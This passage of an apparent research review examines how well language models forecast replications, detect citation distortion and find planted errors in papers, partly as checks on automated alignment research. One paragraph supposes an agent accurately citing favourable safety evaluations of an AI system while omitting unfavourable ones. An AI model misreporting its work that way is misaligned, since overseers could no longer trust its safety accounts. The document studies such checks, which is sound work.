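Chakravorti and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that the hybrid markets "consistently matched or outperformed" both the bots and the people. Seventeen of the 30 claims replicated. The bots on their own predicted that all 30 would, so they were right 17 times, while the hybrid markets were right 16 times. The published prices imply Brier scores of about 0.249 for the bots and 0.246 for the hybrids, both very close to the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would score. On the 15 claims that all three kinds of market covered, the people alone did slightly better, scoring about 0.24, while the bots and the hybrids both scored about 0.26.

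The bots' prices all lay between 0.61 and 0.76, but they tended to be slightly higher for claims that replicated, which gives an AUC of 0.62. The hybrid prices have an AUC of 0.65. With only 30 claims, either figure could easily be due to luck.

The people-only market for one sociology claim also has an inconsistent entry. Its final price is listed as 0.23, which should mean "will not replicate", but the prediction beside it is "replicated". If the correct price was 0.77, the hybrid market's large advantage over people in sociology almost disappears (an average error of 0.424 compared with 0.428).

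In July 2026, a group that had used several language models to examine the paper posted a review on PREreview. The review pointed out the bots' unanimous predictions, the inconsistent price and the overstated conclusion. The reviewers could find these faults without a forecast, by comparing the paper's claims with its own tables, and anyone who doubted a criticism could check it the same way. An author who received only a low replication score wouldn't know what specifically to correct.

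### Predicting a result that nobody has seen

Forecasting a replication is easier in one respect than forecasting a new experiment, because the original result is known. Several benchmarks test how well models predict results without that information.

BrainBench, which Luo, Rechardt and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early success. It shows a model two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with the real finding and one with the result changed so that the abstract still makes sense. The model's choice is the version whose text it predicts better. Language models chose the real abstract 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human experts. Those models are now long out of date, but a newer model could also score well by knowing what neuroscientists usually find. It would then tend to reject real results that were unusual.

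In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a system for a task closer to automated alignment research. Given two ideas for improving an AI method, it predicts which will do better on a benchmark. They fine-tuned a language model on past pairs of ideas and let it look up related papers. It picked the better idea 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models without this training did no better than chance, including OpenAI's o3, then among the strongest. The system might therefore help researchers choose which experiments to run.

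Prediction would be a weaker check on experiments that an agent says it has already run. Suppose agents submit 1,000 reports on which of two methods won, and 100 of the reports are wrong. A predictor that is right 77% of the time, with errors unrelated to the agents', would disagree with 77 of the wrong reports and 207 of the correct ones. If it flagged every disagreement, 27% of the flagged reports would be wrong, and the rest would include many of the surprising discoveries that make experiments worth running. It would also usually pass an unsound report that happened to name the right winner.

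Results are less encouraging on *SciPredict*, a benchmark of 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. These scores can't be compared with the 77% because the questions are not choices between two options. The experts were much better than the models tested at judging which of their own predictions to trust. When experts thought a result was predictable without running the experiment, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 5% when they thought it was not. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their confidence.

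### Has the model already read the answer?

Many replication results have been public for years, so a language model's training data may include the fact that a famous psychology finding failed to replicate. In that case, a correct forecast shows only that the model memorized the result.

This objection is most serious for tests on well-known studies. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) has language models answer as if they were participants in a study, then checks whether the original effect appears in their answers. The effects appeared for some of the studies that had replicated with people, but rarely for those that had failed to replicate. Small open models did about as well as the much larger GPT-4o. The models may have simulated people well, but they may also have learned the published findings and later criticism of them.

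The objection applies much less to the Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams made their first-round forecasts before the outcomes were published, and the deadline for the second round was in January 2026, about three months before SCORE released its main results. In the third round, five of the 46 replications were still unfinished when the organisers scored the entries. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement after the first round. The hybrid markets also ran before publication. Now that the SCORE outcomes are public, however, new language models may be trained on them, so a high score on those claims will no longer be good evidence that a model can predict replication.

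Wen, Si and colleagues guarded against the problem by testing on papers that appeared after their model's training data ended. The system was 77% accurate on the main test and 64% accurate on a separate set of unpublished ideas. The unpublished ideas may simply have been harder to judge, but 64% is the safer estimate of its accuracy on ideas from an AI agent.

Even when the outcomes are secret, a language model's training data may contain clues to them. By the time someone tries to replicate a ten-year-old paper, other researchers have cited it, built on it or quietly stopped mentioning it. These clues are legitimate evidence about an old claim, but they don't exist for a result that an agent has just produced.

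## Citation distortion and whether models can detect it

Checking a citation is a narrower, more concrete task than forecasting a replication. The checker reads the cited source and judges whether it supports the sentence that cites it. This matters because papers take many of their claims from earlier work, so citations can introduce unsound claims even when a paper's own experiment is flawless.

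Citation distortion is the drift of a claim away from its evidence as papers cite it selectively, inaccurately or through intermediaries. Imagine a study of 200 adults in which those who walked every day slept slightly better. Later authors could mislead their readers about the evidence on walking and sleep in several ways:

- They cite a study that does not exist. Language models sometimes invent plausible references, so this fault has become a particular worry with AI-written text.
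- They misquote the real study, for example by writing that walkers slept worse.
- They state its finding too strongly. "Walking improves sleep" turns a correlation into a cause, and "walking helps children sleep" extends the finding to people nobody studied.
- They cite the study accurately but leave out three larger studies that found no link.

A checker can often catch an invented reference with a database search, though it may wrongly flag a real but obscure source. It has to read the cited source to catch a misquotation or an overstatement. A one-sided literature is the hardest to catch because each citation in it may be correct.

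### A five-sentence letter about opioids

In 1980 *The New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. Becker recounts in a BMJ editorial that they had records on 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. *Opioid Consumption After Upper Extremity Surgery* reports that they found four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no history of it.

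By March 2017, other publications had cited the letter 608 times. A team that included the drug-safety researcher David Juurlink read the citations. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, the citing authors used the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction in 72% of cases, and did not mention that the patients were in hospital in 81%.

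Each step of this drift can look harmless. One author writes that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics, which is accurate. Another drops the word "hospital", and the claim is still true of the patients in the letter. A third applies the shortened claim to people who take opioids for months at home. Porter and Jick did not study such people; their patients were in hospital for brief stays, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis*. Juurlink and his co-authors believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction, but a citation count cannot measure how many prescriptions the letter influenced.

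Quoting the letter accurately would have solved only part of the problem. Juurlink's team also wrote that the letter contained "no evidence" for its conclusion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *how a 101 word letter in an academic journal helped fuel the opioid epidemic*. A citation check compares a sentence with its source, so an accurate report of an unsound claim will pass.

### A muscle disease and 220,553 chains of citations

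Distortion is harder to see when it is spread over hundreds of papers than when it concerns a five-sentence letter that anyone can look up. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β-amyloid and are injured by it. β-amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them that dealt with it.

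Greenberg compared ten papers with original data on the claim. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers, an average of about 50 each, compared with about two for each critical paper.

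Greenberg calls this citation bias. Rivalry between laboratories does not explain it, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones. One of the two contained data that its authors never cited again, though they cited other original data on β-amyloid 104 times.

Reviews then multiplied the effect. A review contains no new data, but later authors can cite it as support for the claim, and others can cite those authors in turn. Greenberg counted 220,553 such citation chains in favour of the claim and 28 against it. Four reviews by one research group were part of 95% of all the chains. Nobody had refuted the data against the claim, but later authors ignored it.

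Some citations also changed what the source had reported. One paper found neither β-amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and found the precursor in only a "few fibres" of the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation. In another case, a paper suggested that β-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage, though no experiment in between had confirmed this.

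The distortions also appeared in funded grant proposals. Greenberg obtained nine that relied on the claim and found citation bias or invented support in eight.

In Greenberg's simulation, where authors who cited supportive data also cited the equivalent critical data, five of the six neglected papers became leading authorities in the network. Much of the claim's apparent strength therefore came from the choice of references. Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and how common the pattern is cannot be judged from one network.

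Authors can make such choices honestly. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher recalls citing three twin studies in talks on children's language disorders, all of which pointed to a strong genetic effect. For a year or two, the researcher forgot to mention a fourth study with very different results, despite having worked with its authors. The researcher noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review.

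### How often authors misquote their sources

The best estimate for medicine comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025). It pooled 46 studies in which people compared about 32,000 quotations with their sources. A quotation here means any statement attributed to a source, whether quoted exactly or paraphrased. The review estimated that 16.9% of quotations contained errors and 8.0% contained major errors, meaning that the source did not support the statement at all. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. At these rates, a paper with 45 citations would contain three or four major errors on average.

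The rate varied widely between studies, and a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s. Their earlier paper, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), estimated 25.4%, but the new estimate is lower because the method changed. Some studies had counted references, which authors often cite several times, and the new analysis corrects for this. The new method gives 17.0% when applied to the 28 studies in the 2015 analysis.

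### The telephone effect

*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) examines whether research findings change when other papers cite them. The researchers' program compared each sentence reporting a finding from a single source with the results and conclusions in that source. A trained model scored each pair of sentences from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (the same claim), and the highest score became the citation's fidelity score. The program produced about 13 million pairs. Fidelity was higher when authors cited their own work, recent work, papers in their own field or papers that were free to read.

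These patterns are only correlations, so Chen and colleagues also built about 50,000 matched pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair cited the same claim from the same original paper, and both were published in the same field and year. One also cited an intermediary, another paper that had cited the original. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on fidelity to the original than their matches.

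The matching supports a causal reading because it rules out the possibility that the difference arises from some claims being harder to summarise, or from fields and years having different habits. But the citing authors may still have differed in care. Someone who cites many papers may spend less time on each, and would then score lower without copying anything from an intermediary. Chen and colleagues also found that fidelity tended to be lower when the intermediary's own citation had scored low. This fits the idea that authors repeat each other's distortions, although both citations could also be inaccurate because the claim is hard to summarise.

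The effect is small, at 1.5% of the range of possible scores. Chen and colleagues also warn that a low score does not necessarily mean a miscitation, since an author may be summarising in more general terms. The result is evidence that intermediaries matter, but not that they cause many serious errors.

### How an automated checker works

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Opioids rarely cause addiction in people with chronic pain" and cites the 1980 letter. A typical checker works in three steps:

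1. It extracts the citing sentence, adds nearby sentences if the meaning depends on them, and matches the citation to an entry in the reference list.
2. It retrieves the passages in the source that are closest in meaning to the sentence.
3. A language model reads the sentence beside those passages and judges whether they support it.

In this example, the model should detect that the letter was about hospital patients. But if the source is long and mentions the hospital only in its methods section, retrieval may miss that passage because it shares few words with the citing sentence. The model would then approve the citation without seeing that detail. Giving the model the whole source avoids this risk, but the model can then miss the detail among thousands of others. Zubeldia and colleagues found that enforcing retrieval helped in astrophysics but not in machine learning.

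### A test on biomedical citations

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature* (Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu) compared the two approaches on real citations that people had labelled. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), found 55 of 220 errors (25% recall) with the whole source article in its prompt and 113 (51%) with the three-step method. Accuracy was 69% both times, so the 58 extra errors it caught must have come with roughly 58 extra false alarms.

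Another group reports that 39% of the citations in this dataset are wrong. If that share holds for the test citations, roughly 62% of the three-step method's flags would be correct, and it would wrongly flag about 20% of accurate citations. The whole-article method would flag far fewer citations, but about 85% of its flags would be correct. A checker that approved every citation would be 61% accurate.

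Sarol and colleagues then ran the three-step method on 2,898 citations to 100 heavily cited articles, and it flagged 34% of the citations. The method misses half of the errors and raises many false alarms, so 34% isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate, although they take it as confirmation that errors are common.

The labels themselves are also uncertain. Sarol and colleagues report how well human annotators agreed using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

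kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The annotators' kappa was 0.96 for which text belonged to a citation but only 0.31 for whether the citation was accurate. If two annotators each marked 39% of citations as wrong, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.31 would mean they agreed about 67% of the time. The model matched the final labels about as often. Some of its apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels, and a better model might not score much higher.

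People can agree more closely than this. Seven studies in Baethge and Jergas's review reported a kappa, and the average was 0.73. Clear definitions probably help, and Baethge and Jergas note that people may agree more on major errors than on minor ones.

### High scores on planted errors, low scores on real ones

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its checker, also called BibAgent, first uses a small model to look for a passage that clearly supports or contradicts the citing sentence. To save effort, it sends only the unclear cases to a large language model, which answers five times. The majority answer decides the case, but if fewer than 60% of the answers agree, BibAgent leaves it for a person.

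Li and colleagues also built a test called MisciteBench, which contains 6,350 false or misleading citations, 25 for each of 254 recent papers from different fields. A language model wrote the citations, and experts checked them. When the source text was available, BibAgent caught and correctly explained 80% to 100% of the errors, depending on which language model it used. The same language models scored 55% to 97% when they simply read the whole source.

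These scores overstate how well BibAgent would do in practice. It had three attempts at each error and passed if any one of them was right. A checker with a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass 97% of the time under this rule (1 − 0.3³), but a real user would not know which attempt to believe. MisciteBench also contains no accurate citations, so it can't measure false alarms. A checker must explain each error correctly, so it can't score well just by flagging everything, but it could still score well and wrongly flag many accurate citations.

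Results on real journal citations are far worse. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on two datasets using the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. On SciFact, a collection of short scientific claims paired with abstracts, the best model's average F1 across three labels (supported, contradicted and not enough information) was 87%. On 222 citations from real journals, no model's F1 for the "contradicted" label exceeded 30%. A checker with an F1 of 30% might find 30% of the errors and be right in 30% of its flags.

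The gap exists partly because each SciFact claim makes a single point, while a journal sentence may make several. Huang and colleagues also counted partly accurate citations as errors, and these are harder to judge. Before extra training, a small model seemed to judge claims by topic alone. It approved the claim that 90% of sudden infant deaths happen before six months of age, although the abstract contained neither figure.

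Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do much better. BibAgent's near-perfect scores are weak evidence of that, though, because planted errors with clear explanations are probably easier to find than accidental ones.

### When the checker can't read the source

Many papers are behind paywalls. In that case BibAgent looks at how later papers describe the source. It groups their descriptions into statements and gives each statement a weight that depends on how prominent the later papers are. Each statement then counts as +1 if it supports the citation, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither:

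score = Σ (vote × weight), where the weights add up to 1

BibAgent approves the citation if the score is above 0.3 and flags it if the score is below −0.3. It gives no verdict if it finds fewer than six later papers or if those papers disagree too much. On the simpler MisciteBench errors, this method scored between 54% and 80%, compared with 2% to 36% for models that searched the web for the missing source.

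The method assumes that later papers describe the source correctly, and the opioid letter shows how that assumption can fail. Suppose BibAgent could not read the letter and had to check the claim that opioids rarely lead to addiction. If all 608 citations had equal weight, the 72% that cited the letter for this claim would count in its favour. Even if all the others counted against it, the score would be 0.44, enough for approval, although the disagreement might lead BibAgent to decline. If every citing paper repeated the distortion, there would be no disagreement to trigger that safeguard. Li and colleagues concede that the method could reproduce "collective misconceptions".

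Requiring six papers helps only if each paper's description comes from an independent reading of the source. In Greenberg's network, papers that had all relied on the same few reviews would count as separate evidence. Language models can also make the same errors, so adding more models to judge the same descriptions may not help. A new result from an automated alignment researcher may have no later papers citing it.

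### Why a one-sided literature can pass every check

Suppose a review states that four studies found β-amyloid in patients' muscle fibres, and cites the four supportive papers from Greenberg's network. A perfect citation checker would approve all four citations, but it would not open the six critical papers because the review doesn't cite them.

Such a checker would still have caught some of the problems in the network. It would have flagged the three papers that cited weak results as confirmation, but those citations contributed to only 7,848 of the 220,553 supportive chains, or less than 4%. It would also have flagged hypotheses cited as facts. BibAgent has an error category for reviews cited as if they were original data, which could catch some of the chains that ran through reviews. But none of these flags would show that 94% of the citations went to one side. Human checks have the same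 gap. Baethge and Jergas note that none of their 46 studies looked for citations that authors should have included but didn't.

To find omissions, a checker has to start from the claim instead of the citing sentence. It would search for every study with data on the claim, sort the studies by what they found, and compare them with the reference list. Greenberg did this by screening 766 papers. Language models could do much of that reading, but the three checkers described here do not attempt it. A checker would also have to judge which omissions matter, since an author may have a good reason to leave out a weak or irrelevant study.

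An overall safety assessment could mislead in the same way. An agent might accurately cite eight evaluations in which a new AI system behaved well and leave out two in which it did not. If the developer never published those two, even a perfect literature search would miss them, so the checker would need a record of every evaluation the developer ran.

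## Finding errors inside a paper

A citation checker can compare a sentence with the source it cites, but a reviewer looking for errors inside a paper usually has no second document to compare it with. The reviewer has to notice that a proof skips a case, that the abstract doesn't match a table, or that the authors never explain how they measured their main outcome. Researchers test how well AI reviewers do this by giving them papers with known errors and counting how many of those errors they report.

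### Real errors and planted errors

Some tests use real errors that the authors later admitted, usually in a correction or retraction. In others, the tester plants an error by changing a number, an argument or a description in a real paper, then gives the altered copy to the reviewer.

Errors that scientists have admitted are real mistakes, and the admission settles any argument about whether they are errors. But an error has to be noticed before its author can admit it, so the test leaves out errors that everyone missed. The list of errors in a paper may also be incomplete, in which case a reviewer loses marks for finding a new one. Retraction notices are public, so a model may have read them in training.

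A tester who plants errors in a paper knows exactly what changed, can make hundreds of errors with little effort, and can run the reviewer on the unaltered paper to count false alarms. The tester can also use papers newer than the models' training data. But the tester, or more often a language model the tester uses, decides what an error looks like and how hard it is to find. A high score shows that a reviewer can find that sort of error, which may not be the sort that researchers make.

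### Two tests from 2025

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 papers with 91 errors that the original authors had confirmed. The errors came from withdrawn preprints and from comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a confirmed error. Son and colleagues counted every other flag as false, which could be unfair to the models, but experts who checked a few of the papers found only one extra flag that was right (the authors had written square centimetres instead of square metres). One withdrawn mathematics paper had a gap in its core arguments that undermined most of its results, but o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both objected only to the one section that the gap did not affect.

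*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 machine-learning papers, each altered by a language model to include one error that undermines a key claim. GPT-5, the best of five models tested, pointed to the right passage in 39.1% of the papers with ten guesses and in 19.2% with three. To keep the errors hard to find, Xi and colleagues discarded any that the model that wrote them judged too easy or could find again in the altered paper. Only about 7% of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote survived the filters.

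Models scored higher in 2026 than SPOT's 21%, but these scores don't form a trend. SPOT tested older models on real errors, many of them duplicated images that a text-only reviewer couldn't see. The FLAWS score isn't comparable either, because it depends on how many easy errors the filters removed.

Three benchmarks from 2026 used planted errors to test stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, so the figures below probably understate how many errors current AI reviewers catch.

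### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, ranging from statistical mistakes to conclusions that generalise too far. The first set was too basic, and the models caught nearly all of it, so Litvak made the errors harder to catch, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes.

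GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors, more than any other system. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42, and two commercial reviewers, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, caught 57 and 30. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, which caught 59, but with only 100 errors, a difference of this size may be due to chance. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial reviewers raised the total to 93.

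Systems that made more comments tended to catch more errors. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it caught. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right, though some probably were, because the original papers had flaws of their own. The eleven systems in Litvak's results together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, but anyone who wanted all 93 catches would have to sort through the comments to find them.

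Litvak checked only a sample of the planted errors by hand, so a few of the 100 may not be real errors.

### Errors of omission

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the disclosures about preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about both, because without them a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

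An inserted mistake is present in the text and often conflicts with another sentence. After a deletion, every remaining sentence may be true, so the reviewer has to know what that kind of paper should contain and notice what is missing. Litvak points to an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document.

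Some of these gaps may not be errors. Many honest authors leave out a disclosure, and a reviewer that asked for every missing detail would make many unwelcome comments. Training reviewers to be less fussy may therefore make them worse at catching omissions.

### Whole review systems and their users

The quality of an AI review can depend on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared a single prompt with three complete review systems. One of them, OpenAIReview, comes from the University of Chicago, where most of the team works. It reads a paper one passage at a time, together with the neighbouring passages and a summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far, which it updates after each passage. At the end, it merges comments that make the same point.

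A language model planted the errors, and a second model removed edits that looked like typos or were not clearly wrong. The main results cover 24 papers from eight fields. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. It caught:

- 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis
- 83% of false claims
- 70% of errors in the reasoning of proofs
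- 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a reversed sign

The single prompt did almost as well on formulas (46%), so OpenAIReview's method helped mainly with errors that a reader has to judge in context. The method's recall ranged from 92% in econometrics to 46% in computational complexity, but each field had only three papers.

The other two systems did worse than most of the single prompts. Reviewer3 caught 27% of the errors, and coarse, an open-source system that Nguyen and colleagues ran only with cheaper models, caught at most 21%. Both report only their five to ten most important comments on each paper, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test that counts every error. Combining OpenAIReview's results from six models raised the share of errors caught to 83.3%.

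A team member checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and found that 33 were valid, two were not errors and five were unclear. A reviewer would lose credit for rightly ignoring a harmless edit, but some edits could inflate scores because they produced garbled formulas that are probably easy to spot.

Nguyen and colleagues also made OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, available to the public and collected votes on its comments. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model then sorted the disliked comments by likely problem, classing 109 as false alarms, 49 as trivial, 43 as unreasonable requests for detail, and 63 as correct points that the author had apparently dismissed.

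The votes are weak evidence of precision because users voted on only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments, and those who voted may not be typical. Users could also mark a comment as resolved, but this is weak evidence that they had fixed the problem. They resolved 41% of the comments they disliked and only 24% of those they liked, perhaps just to dismiss them.

None of the three 2026 benchmarks tested human reviewers on its planted errors, so we can't tell whether a recall of 71% is better or worse than what people achieve. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI and human comments on 70 real conference papers. People wrote only 39% of all comments but 80% of those on broad matters such as novelty, while the AI systems wrote most of those on notation, claims, experiments and derivations. The comparison shows what each group comments on, but not how often its comments are correct.

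### Results by type and severity

The most detailed results come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026). They took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the training data of every model they used. They made three altered copies of each paper and kept one clean copy. Each altered copy contained four errors, one of each type: citation, numerical, mathematical and general. The 357 errors came in three grades of severity.

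A subtle citation error might change a figure from the cited paper's 14.3% to 16.5%, while a blatant one might call an upper limit a lower limit. A subtle number error changed a count of galaxies from 47,279 to 47,269, and a blatant one changed the number of dwarf galaxies in an abstract to 140 when the paper studied 14.

The table covers eight of the twelve systems and shows the percentage of errors each one caught. The first number in each cell is for astrophysics and the second is for machine learning. The short prompt is a single sentence asking for a referee report. The long prompt is 978 lines explaining what to check and how. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and download papers. Skepthical is the team's own review system, which combines models from three companies with software that checks equations and arithmetic.

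| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
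| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

Citation errors were the hardest for almost every system, since many of them show only when someone opens the source.

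Zubeldia and colleagues conclude that detection rises with severity for every capable system, but the results of their statistical tests are more mixed. The next table averages detection rates across all systems except two small open models that caught almost nothing.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9 / 22 | 13 / 31 | 24 / 52 |
| Numbers | 54 / 57 | 59 / 70 | 72 / 71 |
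| Mathematics | 47 / 55 | 40 / 59 | 59 / 64 |
| General | 54 / 71 | 41 / 45 | 69 / 81 |

In astrophysics, the upward trend was statistically significant only for citations. In machine learning, it was significant for every type except general issues. Severity measures how bad an error is, not how easy it is to find. The "subtle" general issues were often typos or repeated words, which are easier to spot than "clear" ones such as a reference to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper.

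Language models also judged whether each error had been caught. A team member checked the 132 judgments for one paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models counted an error as caught and the team member did not, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

### What prompts, tools and retrieval add

With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5's error detection rate was 49 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in astrophysics and 53 points higher in machine learning. So if a journal says only that it uses "AI review," readers learn very little about how many errors the review will catch.

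The long prompt helped the weaker models most. Gemini's recall rose by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, while GPT-5.5's hardly changed in astrophysics and rose by 17 points in machine learning. Much of the benefit seems to come from naming the kinds of error to look for. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found that adding one instruction to cross-check the paper raised two older open models' recall from 12% to 22%. These figures are far too low to be a guide to current models, but the prompt had a similar effect.

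Tools helped only when the prompt led the agent to use them. With the short prompt, Claude Code read the astrophysics papers and replied without running any programs, and it caught fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line programs. On those papers, it beat the model without tools by 12 points on errors in numbers and 16 points on errors in mathematics. It showed no significant gain on the machine-learning papers, which contain fewer equations and figures.

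Skepthical is built to always download and check the sources of a paper's most important cited statements. In the astrophysics runs, it caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did in those runs.

In machine learning this advantage disappeared. Zubeldia and colleagues judged that someone who knew the field could reject 14 of the 45 machine-learning citation errors without opening the source, compared with 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better. They will not know papers that other agents wrote last week, so a reviewer for automated alignment research would probably need enforced retrieval even though alignment is close to machine learning. Retrieval alone isn't enough. Skepthical's citation module missed errors mainly because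 it had never selected the sentences for checking.

### False alarms

Skepthical's main advantage over a well-prompted model may be its precision. With only a 471-word prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, not significantly different from Skepthical's 71% and 77%. But on the clean copies, 17% of GPT-5.5's flags in astrophysics and 21% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% and 4% of Skepthical's.

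These rates are the share of a system's flags that were false, not the share of sound claims it flagged, so they can rise even when the number of false alarms falls. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the short prompt raised 131 flags, of which 12 were false (9%). With the long prompt it raised 69, of which 9 were false (13%).

Every system in the main comparison except the two small open models had a rate below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, the three models with the long prompt ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%, and the others were below 10%.

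Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems combined, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematics flags accounted for half of all false alarms.

The true rates could be higher or lower. Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clearly false flags and left out ambiguous ones, which lowers the rates. The models that judged the general issues often disagreed, and no person checked their verdicts. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematics flags. If the module misreads an equation, it may raise a false flag and then approve it, or reject a correct flag from another system. Skepthical's lead in precision needs confirmation from an independent judge.

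### From planted errors to natural ones

Suppose an AI developer wants to know what share of the errors in its agents' papers a reviewer will catch. Planted-error scores can answer this only with two further assumptions: that natural errors of each type are about as easy to find as planted ones, and that the developer knows how common each type is. Then:

recall on natural errors = Σ wₜ × rₜ

Here rₜ is the reviewer's recall on planted errors of type t, and wₜ is that type's share of natural errors. The benchmarks measure rₜ, but nobody knows wₜ. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories, and Zubeldia and colleagues planted nearly equal numbers of each type, but neither based that choice on a count of natural errors.

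Overall recall depends heavily on how common each type of error is. If small mistakes in formulas made up 70% of natural errors and OpenAIReview's other three types made up 10% each, its overall recall would be 57%. If formula mistakes made up 10% and the others 30% each, it would be 76%. In the example of 1,000 claims, lowering the reviewer's recall from 71% to 57% would raise the unsound share of the claims it passes from 7.5% to 10.7%. Omissions could matter even more. If errors like the seven that every system missed made up 40% of natural errors instead of 7%, the combined recall of Litvak's systems would fall from 93% to 60%.

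SPOT contains real errors, but it can't show what share of errors is of each kind, because Son and colleagues removed many of the duplicated images that dominated the original collection. Given four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, so its overall score depended heavily on how many of those images they kept.

The assumption that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find is also doubtful. Many planted errors contradict something else in the paper, which is how the testers know they are errors. A natural error may contradict nothing, for example when a bug in an agent's code produces a wrong number and the agent copies it into the table, the abstract and the conclusion. A reviewer who sees only the text may then have nothing to notice. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that models may be especially good at finding the kinds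 of error that models plant. However, natural errors could be easier to find than some planted ones, particularly those in FLAWS, which were selected for difficulty.

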